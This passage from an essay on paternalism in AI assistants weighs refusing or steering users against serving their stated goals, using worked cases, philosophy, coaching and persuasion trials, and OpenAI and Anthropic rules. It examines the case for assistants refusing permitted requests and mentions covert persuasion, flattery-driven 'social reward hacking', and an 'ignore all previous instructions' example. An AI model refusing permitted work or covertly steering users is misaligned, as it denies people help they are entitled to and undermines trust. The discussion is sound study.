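An assistant that withheld films for the sake of Joan's book would meet the last two conditions, unless she had agreed to it. It is less clear whether it would meet the first, because refusing to help someone doesn't normally restrict her freedom. Dworkin gives the example of a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money and leaves that child's inheritance to another child to manage. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what the father interfered with. Similarly, Joan can still find a film herself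 or use another assistant.

A refusal looks more like interference if Joan paid for an assistant that the company promised would do what she asked. The same is true if she relies on the assistant for her messages, calendar and shopping, because she can't easily work around it. Lying to her is more clearly interference. If the assistant pretended it couldn't find anything good to watch, it would deprive her of information she needs to decide what to do.

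Nicolas Cornell argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015) that paternalism can be wrong even without coercion, in the way an insult is wrong, because it expresses that the other person can't judge well for herself. On this account, the company that wrote the rule wrongs Joan even if she can find the film elsewhere in ten seconds. But that is a small wrong, and Joan might reasonably put up with it if the refusals reliably helped her. Anti-paternalists therefore need reasons to doubt that the refusals would reliably help her, too.

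### Whether Joan has hidden preferences to recover

A developer might reply that it is serving Joan's real preferences, with the mistakes removed, rather than imposing its own judgement on her. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this reply assumes there is a perfectly rational person inside Joan whose choices are distorted by human psychology. They see no good reason to believe that such a person exists.

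In one experiment they use as an example, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It seems irrational for the price to depend on whether a student already owns the mug, but the experiment doesn't show which price is the mistake.

Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. A planner who wants to serve Joe's true preference has to ask what he would choose with complete information, full attention, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. This improved Joe, whom they call "SuperReasoner", knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other. If there isn't, he could still take whichever is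 in front without making an error, and the planner would have no true preference to serve.

This is a more serious problem for idealised preferences than for considered ones. Joan tells her friends that she wants to write, so that wish isn't hidden. But even a considered preference can depend on when the person is asked. Infante and colleagues describe a study in which workers chose free snacks for the following week. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. Similarly, Joan might plan four evenings of writing if asked on a Sunday but only one if asked after work on a Wednesday, and neither plan is obviously her real preference.

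Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. They also think a model with two selves may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Beck (2023) argues in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* that preferences can be corrected without assuming an inner rational agent. His approach relies on what philosophers call structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. If Joan intends to finish her book by spring, knows that this will take 40 evenings and plans to write on none of them, her attitudes conflict. An assistant can point that out without a theory of Joan's true self. But she could resolve the conflict by writing more or by dropping the book, and consistency alone doesn't favour either.

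### Conly's defence of coercion

Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), thinks people value autonomy too highly. If a man mistakes antifreeze for a sports drink and won't believe a warning, a decent bystander will grab his arm before he drinks it. Conly argues that many ordinary choices are similar, because people seriously harm themselves through errors in thinking that information often doesn't correct. About 20% of American adults still smoked when she was writing, and she thought most of them probably wished they didn't.

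She would therefore ban cigarettes and trans fats, limit restaurant portions and personal debt, and make people save more. She rejects milder "nudges", which change how options are presented without removing any, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. In her view, nudges manipulate people and still leave them free to choose badly. The only limit she accepts on paternalism is that its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks.

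Conly would let the state interfere with the means people use to reach the goals they set for themselves, but not choose those goals for them, according to *Against autonomy* (2014), a review in Contemporary Political Theory. In *Moral Paternalism* (2018), she adds that people's goals include living up to their own moral values. Her argument fits Joan fairly well, since Joan chose to write the book but keeps choosing to spend her evenings in ways that prevent it.

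Dworkin's review of Conly's *Against Autonomy*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects to punishing people for risking only their own welfare. That matters less for assistants, because refusing to find someone a film is hardly a punishment. Two of his other replies matter more. Conly treats liberty as one good among many, to be traded for more of the others, but Dworkin thinks people should also honour it as part of what makes a life worth living. He also points out that people rank their goals differently. A planner who assumed that health came first would therefore be choosing people's goals for them. Justice Jackson, for example, kept working despite warnings that it would shorten his life, and hospitals let competent patients refuse treatment even though some will choose badly.

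The reply about ranking goals works even for someone who cares only about results. An assistant that put Joan's book first could be wrong about how much it matters to her compared with rest, friends or an evening without plans. And Conly wants a democratically elected government to do the interfering, but Joan can't vote out the managers of a software company.

### What an assistant doesn't know

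Joan types the same request whether she needs a rest or is avoiding a difficult chapter. Suppose that of every 100 evenings when she asks for a film, she is avoiding the book on 30 and needs the rest on 70. If her assistant refuses whenever it thinks she is avoiding the book, and it is right 80% of the time, it will refuse her on 24 evenings when she is avoiding the book and on 14 when she needs the rest.

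By Conly's test, these refusals are worthwhile if a mistaken one harms Joan less than 1.7 times as much as a correct one helps her. But if the assistant is right only 60% of the time, it makes 18 correct refusals and 28 mistaken ones, and the refusals are worthwhile only if a mistaken one harms her less than two thirds as much as a correct one helps. Nobody knows how accurate assistants are at this, partly because there is no reliable record of the evenings on which refusing would have been right.

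An assistant that reads Joan's messages and calendar may know much more about her than the meddling public Mill wrote about could. But it might not know that her sister is ill, or that Joan drove a double shift and can't face a screen full of council minutes. Its developer also has to decide what counts as avoidance. Developers who admire finished projects may regard an evening of television as a failure, and train the assistant to treat their ideal as what is good for Joan.

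*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), which studies how language models respond to vulnerable users, notes that overly restrictive replies lead people to disengage or find ways around the restrictions. Mill similarly expected people with any independence to make a point of doing the opposite of what others tried to force on them. If Joan responds to refusals by moving to an assistant that never mentions the book, she will lose even the reminders.

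Asking her avoids most of these problems. A question such as "Would you like to write first?" wastes a few seconds if it is misplaced, and it lets the person who knows most about the evening decide.

### One rule for a billion people

A friend who misjudges Joan affects only her, but a company that writes a mistaken rule into its assistant can mislead a billion people in the same way at once. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that this could also stop people from discovering the mistake. Science and markets correct themselves because many people try different things and respond to what happens. If one system steers everyone away from an option, few people find out what they are missing. Mill likewise wanted people to try "experiments of living" so that others could see how they turned out.

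Koralus uses pensions as an example. Many employers enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, and these plans often invest in index funds, which buy shares across a whole market. This default may be good for the average employee today. But if it moves enough money into index funds, the economy could become less stable or less innovative. Employees who never had to think about their pensions would then be less prepared to respond.

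A company could instead adapt its rules to each user, but Koralus thinks this would make the rules harder to challenge. If Joan sees a warning about sugar and her neighbour doesn't, they have no shared experience to complain about. He also doubts that people would buy an assistant that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked, and concludes that such an assistant would have to answer partly to someone other than its user. He may underestimate people's willingness to accept limits. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment limited their social media use, though they chose the limits themselves.

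The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Koralus is answering, argues that some steering is unavoidable because someone has to put the options in some order. Koralus thinks this exaggerates the problem, because many choices come out much the same however the options are presented. Whether an assistant can avoid steering depends on the request. If Joan names a film, the assistant has no options to order, but if she asks what to do tonight, any list it gives will influence her, even if the developer claims to be following her wishes.

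Following requests is also a single rule applied to a billion people, and it may push many of them towards what they want in the moment. But Joan and her neighbour ask for different things, so the same rule helps her watch a film and helps him get to choir practice. A rule about the best use of an evening would push them both towards whatever the developer preferred.

### Burdens for other people's benefit

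Refusing Joan a film so that she finishes her book is paternalism, because it is for her own good. An assistant that won't tell an engineer which valve is faulty, so that she works it out and posts a note, isn't being paternalistic, because the purpose is to help other engineers. The cap on accuracy in Acemoglu and colleagues' model isn't paternalistic either, because it is meant to benefit later generations.

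Refusing a request for the user's own good and refusing it for the sake of others raise different moral problems, though people often discuss them as if they were the same. When the refusal is for the sake of strangers, the engineer can't object that she knows her own good best, because nobody claims to be serving it. She can ask why she should lose a night's sleep for them, and who had the right to decide that.

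Mill's principle allows some burdens of this kind. He thought society could make people testify in court and do a fair share of the common defence and other necessary joint work. But he rejected the idea that people owe society every benefit they could provide. A policeman who gets drunk on duty breaks a specific obligation, while a man who gets drunk at home and is less useful the next day usually doesn't. By this standard, an employer could require the engineer to write up faults, and a profession could require its members to practise without AI, but it is much harder to argue that she owes a note to every engineer in the world.

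Fairness also depends on who else takes part. Suppose there are 1,000 engineers, and whenever one of them spends a night working out a fault and writing it up, that saves three nights of work, spread evenly among them all. If everyone does this once a year, each engineer gives up one night and saves three. If only the 100 customers of one company do it, all 1,000 engineers save 0.3 nights each, but only those 100 give up a night. They would have good reason to switch to another assistant.

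Unlike a single company, a law or a professional body could require the same of everyone, and the engineers could hold it to account. Infante and colleagues note that the debate over governments nudging people for the public benefit, such as to pay their taxes on time, is mostly about transparency and democratic accountability. A company would be neither transparent nor democratically accountable if it told the engineer it was withholding the answer for her own development when its real aim was to increase shared knowledge.

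The burden can also be much smaller. The assistant could name the valve, wait until the pump was running, and then offer to draft a note for her to check and post. She could decline. If she accepted, she would learn less than if she had taken the pump apart, but other engineers would still learn about the fault.

### Hard cases

Children are the easiest of the hard cases because Mill excluded them from his principle. He thought that society has all of childhood to make people capable of running their own lives, and is itself to blame if many never learn. An anti-paternalist can therefore support a school assistant that gives hints instead of answers, since the freedom adults should have depends on abilities they develop as children. But the exception is easy to abuse. Mill also applied it to whole peoples he considered immature, and defended despotism over them if it was for their improvement.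 A developer who treated adults with poor self-control like children would be extending the exception in a similar way.

Anti-paternalists can also accept limits that users request in advance, because those users have consented. *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5*, which discusses a book against paternalism, rejects the idea that satellite navigation is paternalistic, since drivers nearly always choose to use it. If Joan asks in the morning for no films until she has written a page, an assistant that refuses to play her one at eight is doing what she asked. But if she cancels the instruction five minutes later, "do what the user asks" doesn't determine which request the assistant should follow. Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery is a reason never to make such an arrangement impossible to leave.

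Compulsive use is a harder case. Soft paternalism, as Dworkin describes it, allows interference only to find out whether someone is acting knowingly and voluntarily. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks another language. A soft paternalist would hold him back until he understood the danger, then let him cross if he still wanted to. An assistant could similarly interrupt someone after six hours of use and ask whether she wants to continue.

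If she says she has been trying to stop, the assistant can help her without overriding her wishes. If she says she is happy, an anti-paternalist has to accept her answer unless she has lost the ability to choose, and some people will come to harm as a result. A general restriction might not help them either. Koralus cites research in which warning labels on sugary drinks had little effect on people with poor self-control but affected and annoyed people who didn't need them.

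The hardest case is a preference that the assistant has shaped. Suppose Joan now prefers films to writing after a year of film suggestions. She still knows her own feelings better than anyone, but the company's product helped shape them. Koralus warns that people discover what they value partly by making decisions, so an assistant involved in many of those decisions could also change the standards they use to judge it.

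Anti-paternalists can accept strict limits on this kind of influence, because the limits restrict the company, not Joan. A developer could stop the assistant from suggesting things just to increase use, and train it to hand personal decisions back to her. Sharma and colleagues list replies that hand a decision back, such as a question about what matters most to the user.

But such limits come too late for a preference that has already changed. If the assistant follows Joan's new preference, the company benefits from having changed it, but if the assistant overrides that preference, the same company has to guess what she would have wanted without its influence. An anti-paternalist can't tell from her request which is better, and so needs another way to judge whether the company influenced her fairly.

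## The case for serving people's considered goals

If a year of film suggestions has changed what Joan wants to do in the evening, her assistant could go by the goal she stated at the start of the year, which was to write a book. That way, nobody has to guess what a wiser Joan would choose.

Two views build on this idea. The milder one is that an assistant should serve goals that users have stated or would endorse, and that users should always be able to overrule it. The stronger one is that an assistant should sometimes decline or redirect a request to protect human abilities, even if the user objects. Most of the proposals below fall under the milder view, including those framed in terms of flourishing and well-being.

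### Helping people with goals they have chosen

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, describe a conflict between a person's present and future selves. Instant help satisfies the present self, but competence also includes the ability to change one's own habits and circumstances. They suggest that assistants could add friction to keep people's abilities from wasting away, and could use evidence and argument to help users change their behaviour if they want this.

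Sunstein's *Brave New World?* (2024) proposes "choice engines", programs that recommend options based on people's answers about their circumstances and preferences. Suppose one car costs $800 more than another but saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years. A buyer with present bias might still choose the cheaper car, but a program need not have that bias. Sunstein describes several degrees of paternalism. A program could list suitable options or put obstacles in the way of poor ones, such as extra clicks or an "are you sure?" message. A highly paternalistic program would forbid poor options.

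Erickson (2026) proposes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that assistants be treated as fiduciaries, people such as doctors or lawyers who have a legal duty to act in a client's best interests and not to profit at the client's expense without consent. An assistant giving advice on business loans would then have to disclose that its developer takes money from payday lenders. It could refuse seriously harmful or illegal requests but still tell an adult about vaping, with a warning. Erickson would consider how severe and likely a harm is, whether it is sudden or gradual, and whether it affects other people.

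A duty of loyalty would stop a company from encouraging Joan to watch more films because her viewing earns it money, but it would do much less for shared knowledge. A loyal assistant would tell the engineer which valve to replace, since that is what she wants and it does her little harm. It would have a reason to suggest a public note only if she had said she wanted to help other engineers.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to offer at least one mode trained for long-term well-being that users could turn on. Users would also choose a role for the assistant. A "concierge" carries out requests, a "collaborator" thinks with the user, and a "coach" challenges the user when it matters. The coach must briefly explain its objections, and the user can overrule them. Developers would train this mode partly on what happened days or weeks later, such as whether people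 regretted a decision or made progress towards a goal.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between "consented guidance" and "technocratic imposition". Under consented guidance, people authorise an assistant to help them act in line with their larger goals, whereas under technocratic imposition someone else sets those goals. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that some people will want an assistant that simply follows instructions.

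### Protecting abilities that people would give up

The computer scientist Stuart Russell comes closer to the stronger view in *Human Compatible* (2019). He worries about "enfeeblement", in which people stop learning how to run their civilisation because machines run it for them. He suggests that machines that understood how much people value autonomy and competence might refuse to take over everything, and that shortsighted people might object. Any one person may see no point in spending years acquiring knowledge that machines already have, but if everyone thinks that way, humanity loses its autonomy. Even so, Russell's main remedy is cultural. He wants people to admire ability and independence more, which would make refusals less necessary.

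One clear advantage of the stronger view is that it doesn't rely on people foreseeing the problem. An optional coach helps only those who turn it on, and the engineer has no personal reason to do so. But an assistant's refusal protects a person's ability only if the person then does the work themselves, which is far from certain.

### An essay at midnight

Omar has joined a writing class because he wants to learn to write. Nobody marks the essays, but he has to read one aloud the next morning. At midnight he hasn't started, and he asks his assistant for a finished essay.

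If the assistant complies, Omar gets some sleep and has something to read. He may learn a little from seeing how the essay is put together. But he gets no practice, and his teacher will spend the morning commenting on a machine's writing. If he does this every week, he may finish the course writing no better than when he began.

An assistant could instead ask Omar about his goal. It might remind him that he joined the class to learn, and offer either the finished essay or half an hour's help with an opening paragraph that he could read out as work in progress. He may not have thought of the second option. If he has been up for three nights with a sick child, he can say so and take the essay. The main risk is that he starts dismissing the question without reading it, as people do with cookie notices. The choice and wording of the options will also influence him, so the question isn't neutral.

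Suppose Omar had told the assistant on Sunday to comment on his drafts but never to write an essay for him. If it later refused to write one, it would be following his own wishes, and he might write a rough page himself and be glad he did. But on Sunday he didn't know that his child would be ill. The assistant has to either stick to the instruction anyway or judge whether he would have allowed an exception.

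An assistant that refused without such an instruction might lead someone who would never have set himself a limit to do some of the writing. But Omar might also go to class with nothing, or turn to another company's assistant, which would write the essay in a minute. And unless the assistant knows why a user wants an essay, it will also refuse people who don't want to become writers and just need some text by morning.

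Asking seems the best starting point for Omar, as it does for Joan, especially since he could lose the class if the assistant refuses unnecessarily. But if he has already made a commitment, the assistant has a good reason to do more than ask.

### How a commitment can work

The formula for present bias shows how strong a commitment needs to be. Suppose Omar's essay has the same numbers as Joan's writing task, with 6 units of effort, 8 of later benefit and a β of 0.6. On Sunday, he values writing on Wednesday at 1.2, but at midnight on Wednesday he values it at −1.2. A finished essay from the assistant takes no effort and teaches him nothing, so he values it at 0 and asks for one instead.

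A commitment adds a penalty, k, if Omar breaks the plan, such as having to admit it to his teacher. He writes the essay if k is more than 1.2.

A larger penalty isn't always better. If he has flu, writing might take 12 units of effort, which is more than the benefit of 8, so even on Sunday he would have agreed that he should rest. On the night, writing is worth 0.6 × 8 − 12 = −7.2, so he will break the commitment if k is less than 7.2. With any penalty between 1.2 and 7.2, he therefore writes on an ordinary night and rests when he is ill. The low end of this range is better, because he still incurs the penalty when he is ill.

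A delay can work without any penalty. Suppose Omar can cancel his instruction whenever he likes, but the cancellation takes effect a day later. He is then deciding about a future evening, when writing is worth 1.2 to him again, so he has no reason to cancel. Allcott and colleagues likewise made people wait before extending their time on social media. A notice period also gives the assistant a rule for choosing between Omar's two conflicting requests. Since he couldn't cancel in time on a night he has flu, he could allow himself one exception a month when he sets up the instruction.

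People who don't foresee their own weakness won't see the need for any of this. If Omar is naive, he is sure on Sunday that he will write on Wednesday. Social media limits are a mildly encouraging precedent, since most people set them when researchers guided them through it. But those limits are easier to enforce, because a phone can measure time on Instagram, while an assistant can't tell whether Omar wrote the draft he shows it.

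### Whether AI coaching gets people to act

Coaching is gentler than a commitment, and researchers have tested it in randomised trials. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) asked 517 workers, almost all in Britain or the United States, to set three career goals for the coming month. One group just typed in their goals. A second group first spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions about their work and priorities. A third group discussed similar topics with an AI coach for about 22 minutes.

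Two weeks later, people rated their own progress on a seven-point scale. The coached group averaged 3.45, the questionnaire group 3.34, and the group with no support 3.02. The difference between coaching and no support is 0.33 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. But the difference between coaching and the questionnaire could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). Much of the benefit may have come from spending 20 minutes thinking about goals, which a questionnaire can also prompt. The researchers counted only the 323 people who passed the attention checks and returned for the follow-up, and they had no independent measure of what people had done.

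The coach did make people feel more accountable, and those who felt more accountable tended to report more progress. But a program that can make people feel answerable to it can also harm them. Kirk and colleagues warn of "social reward hacking", in which a program trained to get high ratings or long conversations may use friendliness and flattery to get them, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Omar's coach could use his sense of obligation to get him to write, or to keep him talking.

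Other trials suggest that AI is better at helping people plan than at getting them to act. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 543 people, a chatbot's guidance and feedback improved people's goals and plans but did not increase their commitment or intention to act. *Bloom* (2025) compared an exercise app with and without an AI coach over four weeks. People with the coach enjoyed exercise more and felt more confident but did not exercise more than people without it. Both groups exercised much more than before, and with only 54 participants the study could easily have missed a modest difference. In *Assessing the Short-Term Efficacy of Digital Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia*, adding chatbot coaching to an online treatment did not significantly improve insomnia.

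The most favourable result comes from *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy*, which compares two ten-month trials, one of human coaches and one of an AI coach. In both trials, coached people reached their goals more than an uncoached control group did, and by a similar margin. This is evidence that an AI coach can help people for longer than a fortnight, but only weak evidence that AI and human coaches are equally good, because they were tested in separate trials with different participants.

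### Making help slower

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) draws on 24 earlier papers to identify several forms of friction. One is to make people contribute something before they get help, so Omar might have to write three sentences about his argument first. Another is to change the answer so that he has to work with it, for example by giving him an outline with gaps.

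Whether people think before using AI seems to matter. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which writers who came up with their own ideas before using AI had more original ideas, and more confidence in their creativity, than writers who had AI from the start. It also cites research in which making people think before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced their reliance on bad advice, though such systems were often less pleasant to use. *Who Thinks First?* itself describes a test of an essay assistant that unlocks once the writer has engaged with the task. The test sensibly compares it with an assistant that unlocks after a similar wait, whatever the writer does, because any benefit might come from the wait alone.

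The people who would benefit most from friction may be the least willing to accept it. *Drag or Traction* (2026) observed six designers using AI to develop ideas. One copied the AI's output word for word when that was easy, then rejected the versions with friction. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but Sunstein reports something similar for calorie labels, which seem to affect people with good self-control more than people without it. A developer who added friction for everyone could lose the careless writers it was meant to help, while annoying careful ones.

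Refusing to give answers has the same problem. As the school trials showed, a tutor that gives only hints can prevent much of the harm to learning, but many students ignore it or try to get the answer out of it.

Defaults are easier to accept because users can change them. If Omar says he is learning to write, his assistant could start by commenting on his drafts and let him switch to finished essays with one click. Many people would probably leave the setting alone. Sunstein points out that this inertia can also do harm, for example by keeping people in unsuitable pension plans. A default based on a goal the user has just stated is more likely to suit them than one chosen for everybody.

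### Arguing openly and steering in secret

A developer who wanted Omar to write could have the assistant argue for writing openly or quietly work the argument into other conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested both approaches on political opinions.

They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

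This doesn't show that honesty makes an argument more persuasive, because the open conversation was devoted to the policy, while the covert chatbot argued only when the policy came up, which may not have been often. Hidden steering might work better on a choice that comes up every day, such as whether to write an email oneself.

The effect of an open conversation also fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, 8 or 9 would remain, still far more than the covert chatbot achieved.

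These findings make hidden steering hard to defend, even for a developer who cares only about outcomes. On the evidence so far, it achieves very little. It also takes away Omar's chance to object, and he would have good reason to stop trusting the assistant if he found out. If the assistant argues openly instead, Omar can correct any misunderstanding of what he wants.

Open persuasion has its own dangers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI moved people's views on policy about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, according to Tadepalli's summary in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). A coach that argues this well could talk Omar into a goal that doesn't suit him. This risk is a good reason for Kirk and colleagues' condition that the user should want to be persuaded.

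Yet Tadepalli finds no evidence of AI persuasion on this scale outside experiments. One reason, Velez and colleagues suggest, is that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. People may also resent the attempt, since *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the United States and Britain saw persuasive political outreach as less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom. They might react differently to a coach they had chosen. Open persuasion therefore suits someone like Omar, who has asked for help with his writing, much better than someone who never wanted a coach.

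### When the assistant misjudges the goal

*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) lists several reasons why restricting someone's options for their own good can be unjustified. The helper may have misjudged the person's goals, the person may be acting on well-informed and considered values, or the helper could simply have given the person the relevant information. The last reason counts heavily against refusals, because an assistant can almost always tell Omar why it thinks he should write and then let him decide.

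Assistants may also adjust poorly to individuals. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave language models choices between sooner and later rewards. Some models chose the later reward when prompted to think about the future, but they only partly adapted their choices to the person they were deciding for. A developer who told an assistant to favour the long term might therefore get one that tells everyone to wait, including people with good reasons not to.

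A good average result can hide such mistakes. Sunstein gives the example of reports that tell households how much energy they use, which save people money on average but which some households would pay not to receive. Similarly, a weekly question about writing could help the average user but make others feel guilty about a hobby they had happily given up.

The milder view handles error best when the assistant acts only on goals that people have stated. If it acts on goals it thinks they *would* endorse, it has to guess, and an assistant that guesses confidently can end up following the stronger view without anyone deciding that it should. Stated goals also go out of date, so Omar could put an end date on his instruction that makes the assistant ask him again when the course finishes.

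### Whose idea of a good life

Anderson and colleagues would judge a well-being mode partly by regret, progress towards goals and life satisfaction. Each measure depends on a view about what matters, and each can mislead. If Omar never learns to write, he may not regret it because he may not know what he has missed. His progress will look better if the coach persuades him to choose easier goals. In Schimpf and colleagues' trial, the coach's goals scored 2.0 for specificity on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.75 for goals people set alone. Specific goals are easier to check, but "write 500 words on Tuesdays" could gradually replace "learn to write", especially if a company is measuring progress on the specific goal.

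Laukkonen and colleagues would let users and communities define flourishing for themselves, with many organisations overseeing AI so that no single company's ideal prevails. Erickson expects a person's best interests to mean different things in India, Germany and Nigeria. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that assistants would impose one way of life, but developers would still have influence. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults, labels and the wording of choices can steer people even when a mode is optional, and they want outsiders to be able to check these too.

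Another objection applies even if the assistant understands Omar perfectly. In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein argues that choice engines can respect freedom because people can still choose differently. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine "is that it works". Mill's main argument for leaving people alone, that they know their own interests best, weakens if a machine knows those interests better. People would still be free to choose differently, but they would have less reason to do so.

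The danger is that Omar learns to write but not to organise himself. If he writes only because the coach will ask about it, he may stop when he cancels his subscription. Plenty of writers depend on editors and deadlines in the same way, so this dependence may be worth accepting. The coach could also reduce it by asking less often over time, or by having him set his own deadlines.

### Users who switch to an easier assistant

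The penalty in Omar's commitment has to be more than 1.2 to keep him writing, but he can avoid it by opening another assistant. If switching takes only 0.5 units of trouble, a penalty of 5 in the first assistant deters him no more than a penalty of 0.5 would, and he has the other assistant write his essay. A promise to his teacher works better because it applies whichever assistant he uses.

Anderson and colleagues avoid much of this problem by leaving the ordinary mode in place. Someone who tires of the coach can switch it off and remain a customer, so a developer can offer coaching without driving people away. Some people would probably pay for a mode like this, since participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were willing to pay to keep their limits. But the solution works only because it leaves out everyone who doesn't want a coach.

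The stronger view is incompatible with that concession. If a company refused to write essays for learners, some would switch to competitors and get finished essays again, without even being asked about their goals. Erickson thinks that putting users' interests first can reduce engagement in the short run but build trust over time, and cites medicine and law as professions that have managed it. Doctors have an advantage that AI companies lack, though, because a patient who leaves one doctor for refusing an unsuitable treatment will find that the next has the same duty.

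## Whether users, developers or the law should set the limits

AI companies will share a duty like the one doctors have only if somebody imposes it on all of them. If helpful assistants do reduce shared knowledge, the problem is collective, and there is a good case for not leaving it to an assistant's judgement in each conversation. When the engineer asks which valve to replace, her assistant can't tell how many other engineers worked out a fault by hand that week. Even if it could, it would have no authority to decide that she should be the one to lose a night's sleep doing so. And if it answered some engineers and refused others, those it refused would have no rule to appeal to.

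OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an article about the company's published rules for its models, gives a similar reason for not having models pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people.

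Users, companies and the law could each set limits instead, and each has different weaknesses.

| | Knowledge | Consent | Accountability | Resistance to competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Know their own lives, but not their effect on others | Strongest | Answer to themselves | Can switch to an easier assistant |
| Companies | See many conversations, but little of what happens afterwards | Only through people's choice of product | Mostly to customers and investors | Weak when acting alone |
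| The law | Depends on what companies disclose | By majority, so some people object | To voters and courts | Strongest, within its borders |

### What users can set for themselves

Joan can already tell ChatGPT about her book. It has custom instructions and a memory, so she could state her goal once and ChatGPT could take it into account in later conversations.

But a stored goal may do little to stop an assistant from following a new request. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a later message overrides an earlier one from the same person if the two conflict. Omar's midnight request for an essay would therefore override his Sunday instruction not to write essays for him.

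The Model Spec also has an example of a study mode that students shouldn't be able to turn off. A business has built a tutoring app on OpenAI's model and told it to give hints but no solutions. A school student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, because instructions from the business that runs an app outrank those from the people who use it. Omar could therefore commit to writing his own essays by joining a writing app that refuses to write them. The app would still refuse at midnight, but he could open ChatGPT in another window.

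According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, users can adjust ChatGPT's warmth and use of emoji, and some can choose how long it thinks before answering. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. That preference may be reasonable, but the change also applied to anyone who left the setting alone, including people who would have waited for a better answer.

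People probably won't choose stricter settings unless they are prompted to, as they were in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. An assistant could ask people once a year which skills they want to keep practising. That might help Omar, but it wouldn't lead the engineer to post her note, because posting it serves none of her own goals.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules come first and hold whatever anyone asks. OpenAI's other instructions come next, followed by those from businesses that build on its models, then those from users. Guidelines come last, and a user can change them just by hinting at a different preference. OpenAI puts as many rules as possible at this level, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

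Most of the rules that apply to Joan leave her in charge. The assistant should think about how to help with her long-term goals, and it may politely push back if a request seems against her interests, but it must respect her final decision. Unless it has evidence to the contrary, it should assume that she has a weak preference for "self-actualization" and for humanity's flourishing, but this assumption can never override an instruction. An assistant that followed these rules might ask her about the trams, but it would still find her a film.

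Under OpenAI's rules, the engineer would also get her answer. OpenAI tells its models never to act directly to benefit humanity unless someone explicitly instructs them to, so they couldn't hide the faulty valve from her for the sake of shared knowledge. The company also promises not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. This promise comes closest to protecting collective capacity, but it covers how people use the models and doesn't address a loss that millions of harmless requests accidentally cause.

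OpenAI is stricter about relationships. A root rule forbids the assistant from having any relationship with a user that undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human contact. If a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, the assistant should help her think about it and leave the decision to her. Users can't switch this rule off, even if they are adults who want an exclusive romance with a chatbot. The rule protects their ties to other people but doesn't mention protecting practical abilities, such as writing a book or repairing a pump.

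Another root rule forbids the assistant from pursuing revenue for OpenAI. If a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, the assistant should point out that the free plan may be enough. In its 2026 article, OpenAI also says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone still has to decide which time is beneficial, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model a company can't tell that from how long a user stays.

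These rules come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI has revised it since, most recently in August 2026, but its revision notes list no changes to these rules. The most substantial additions concern teenagers.

Anthropic relies more on its model's character. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. The document explains the company's intentions and reasons at length because Anthropic thinks this makes the model more likely to develop good values. A model with good judgement could notice that Omar has a sick child and make an exception. But people find it harder to predict what such a model will do, or to show that it has broken a rule.

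The two companies seem to want similar relationships between users and their assistants. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a staff report for the technology commission that advises Virginia's legislature, quotes Anthropic as wanting Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users without their seeing it as more than it is. Anthropic has also developed a research scale for rating how far a conversation might disempower someone. The scale treats reliance as a matter of degree, so it rates asking Claude whether to send a message very differently from handing over every decision.

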